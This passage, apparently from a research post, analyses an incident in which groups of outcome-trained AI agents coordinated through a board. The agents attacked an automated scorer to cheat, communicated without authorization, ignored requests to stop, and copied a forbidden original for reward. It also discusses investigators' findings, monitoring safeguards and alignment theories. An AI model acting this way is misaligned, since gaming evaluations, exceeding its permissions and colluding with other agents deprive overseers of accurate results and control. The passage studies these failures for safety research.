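The board began with one agent's request for help. An agent that arrived about ten hours later became an important coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Recipients often passed parts of these on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to this coordinator. The agents also developed shared signals for claiming a job, pausing and vetoing. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others, and agents with little time left came under pressure from recruiters to volunteer. But agents also got in one another's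 way and sometimes ignored requests to stop.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it, and that stealing the answers was less important. The agents could already produce the answers, but believed the scorer would reject any they hadn't obtained as intended. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass by cheating. The agents were wrong about the scorer, which did not check how they had found an answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

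The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although some of the agents under study ran on the same model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigation did not cover how training had led to the behaviour. A reader called the terms extremely restrictive in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong. Someone also asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honour it.

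These agents were trained to pursue outcomes. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded, which reinforced the behaviour. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication. The incident is therefore evidence about assemblies in general, not about assemblies of small, human-like steps that individually pursue no goal. It fits Christiano's view that harmful aims come from particular training pressures about as well as it fits MIRI's view that such aims come with capability.

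The evidence is fairly strong for groups of outcome-trained agents. The investigators judged that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have made the group's progress alone, so checking a single agent's ability would have underestimated what the group could do. However, the individual agents were not harmless, since they often recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. OpenAI says that the automatic review it uses in its products would have flagged many of their actions, and that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It had turned such safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

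The agents that sacrificed their own tasks had little or nothing to gain for their own scores, which is a warning for methods like MONA that work by changing what training rewards. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began when agents carried over habits from training in which they were supposed to work together. If so, an agent rewarded for one step at a time might still have a habit of helping its peers when it joins a group, and keep helping them when the group pursues something its overseers never approved.
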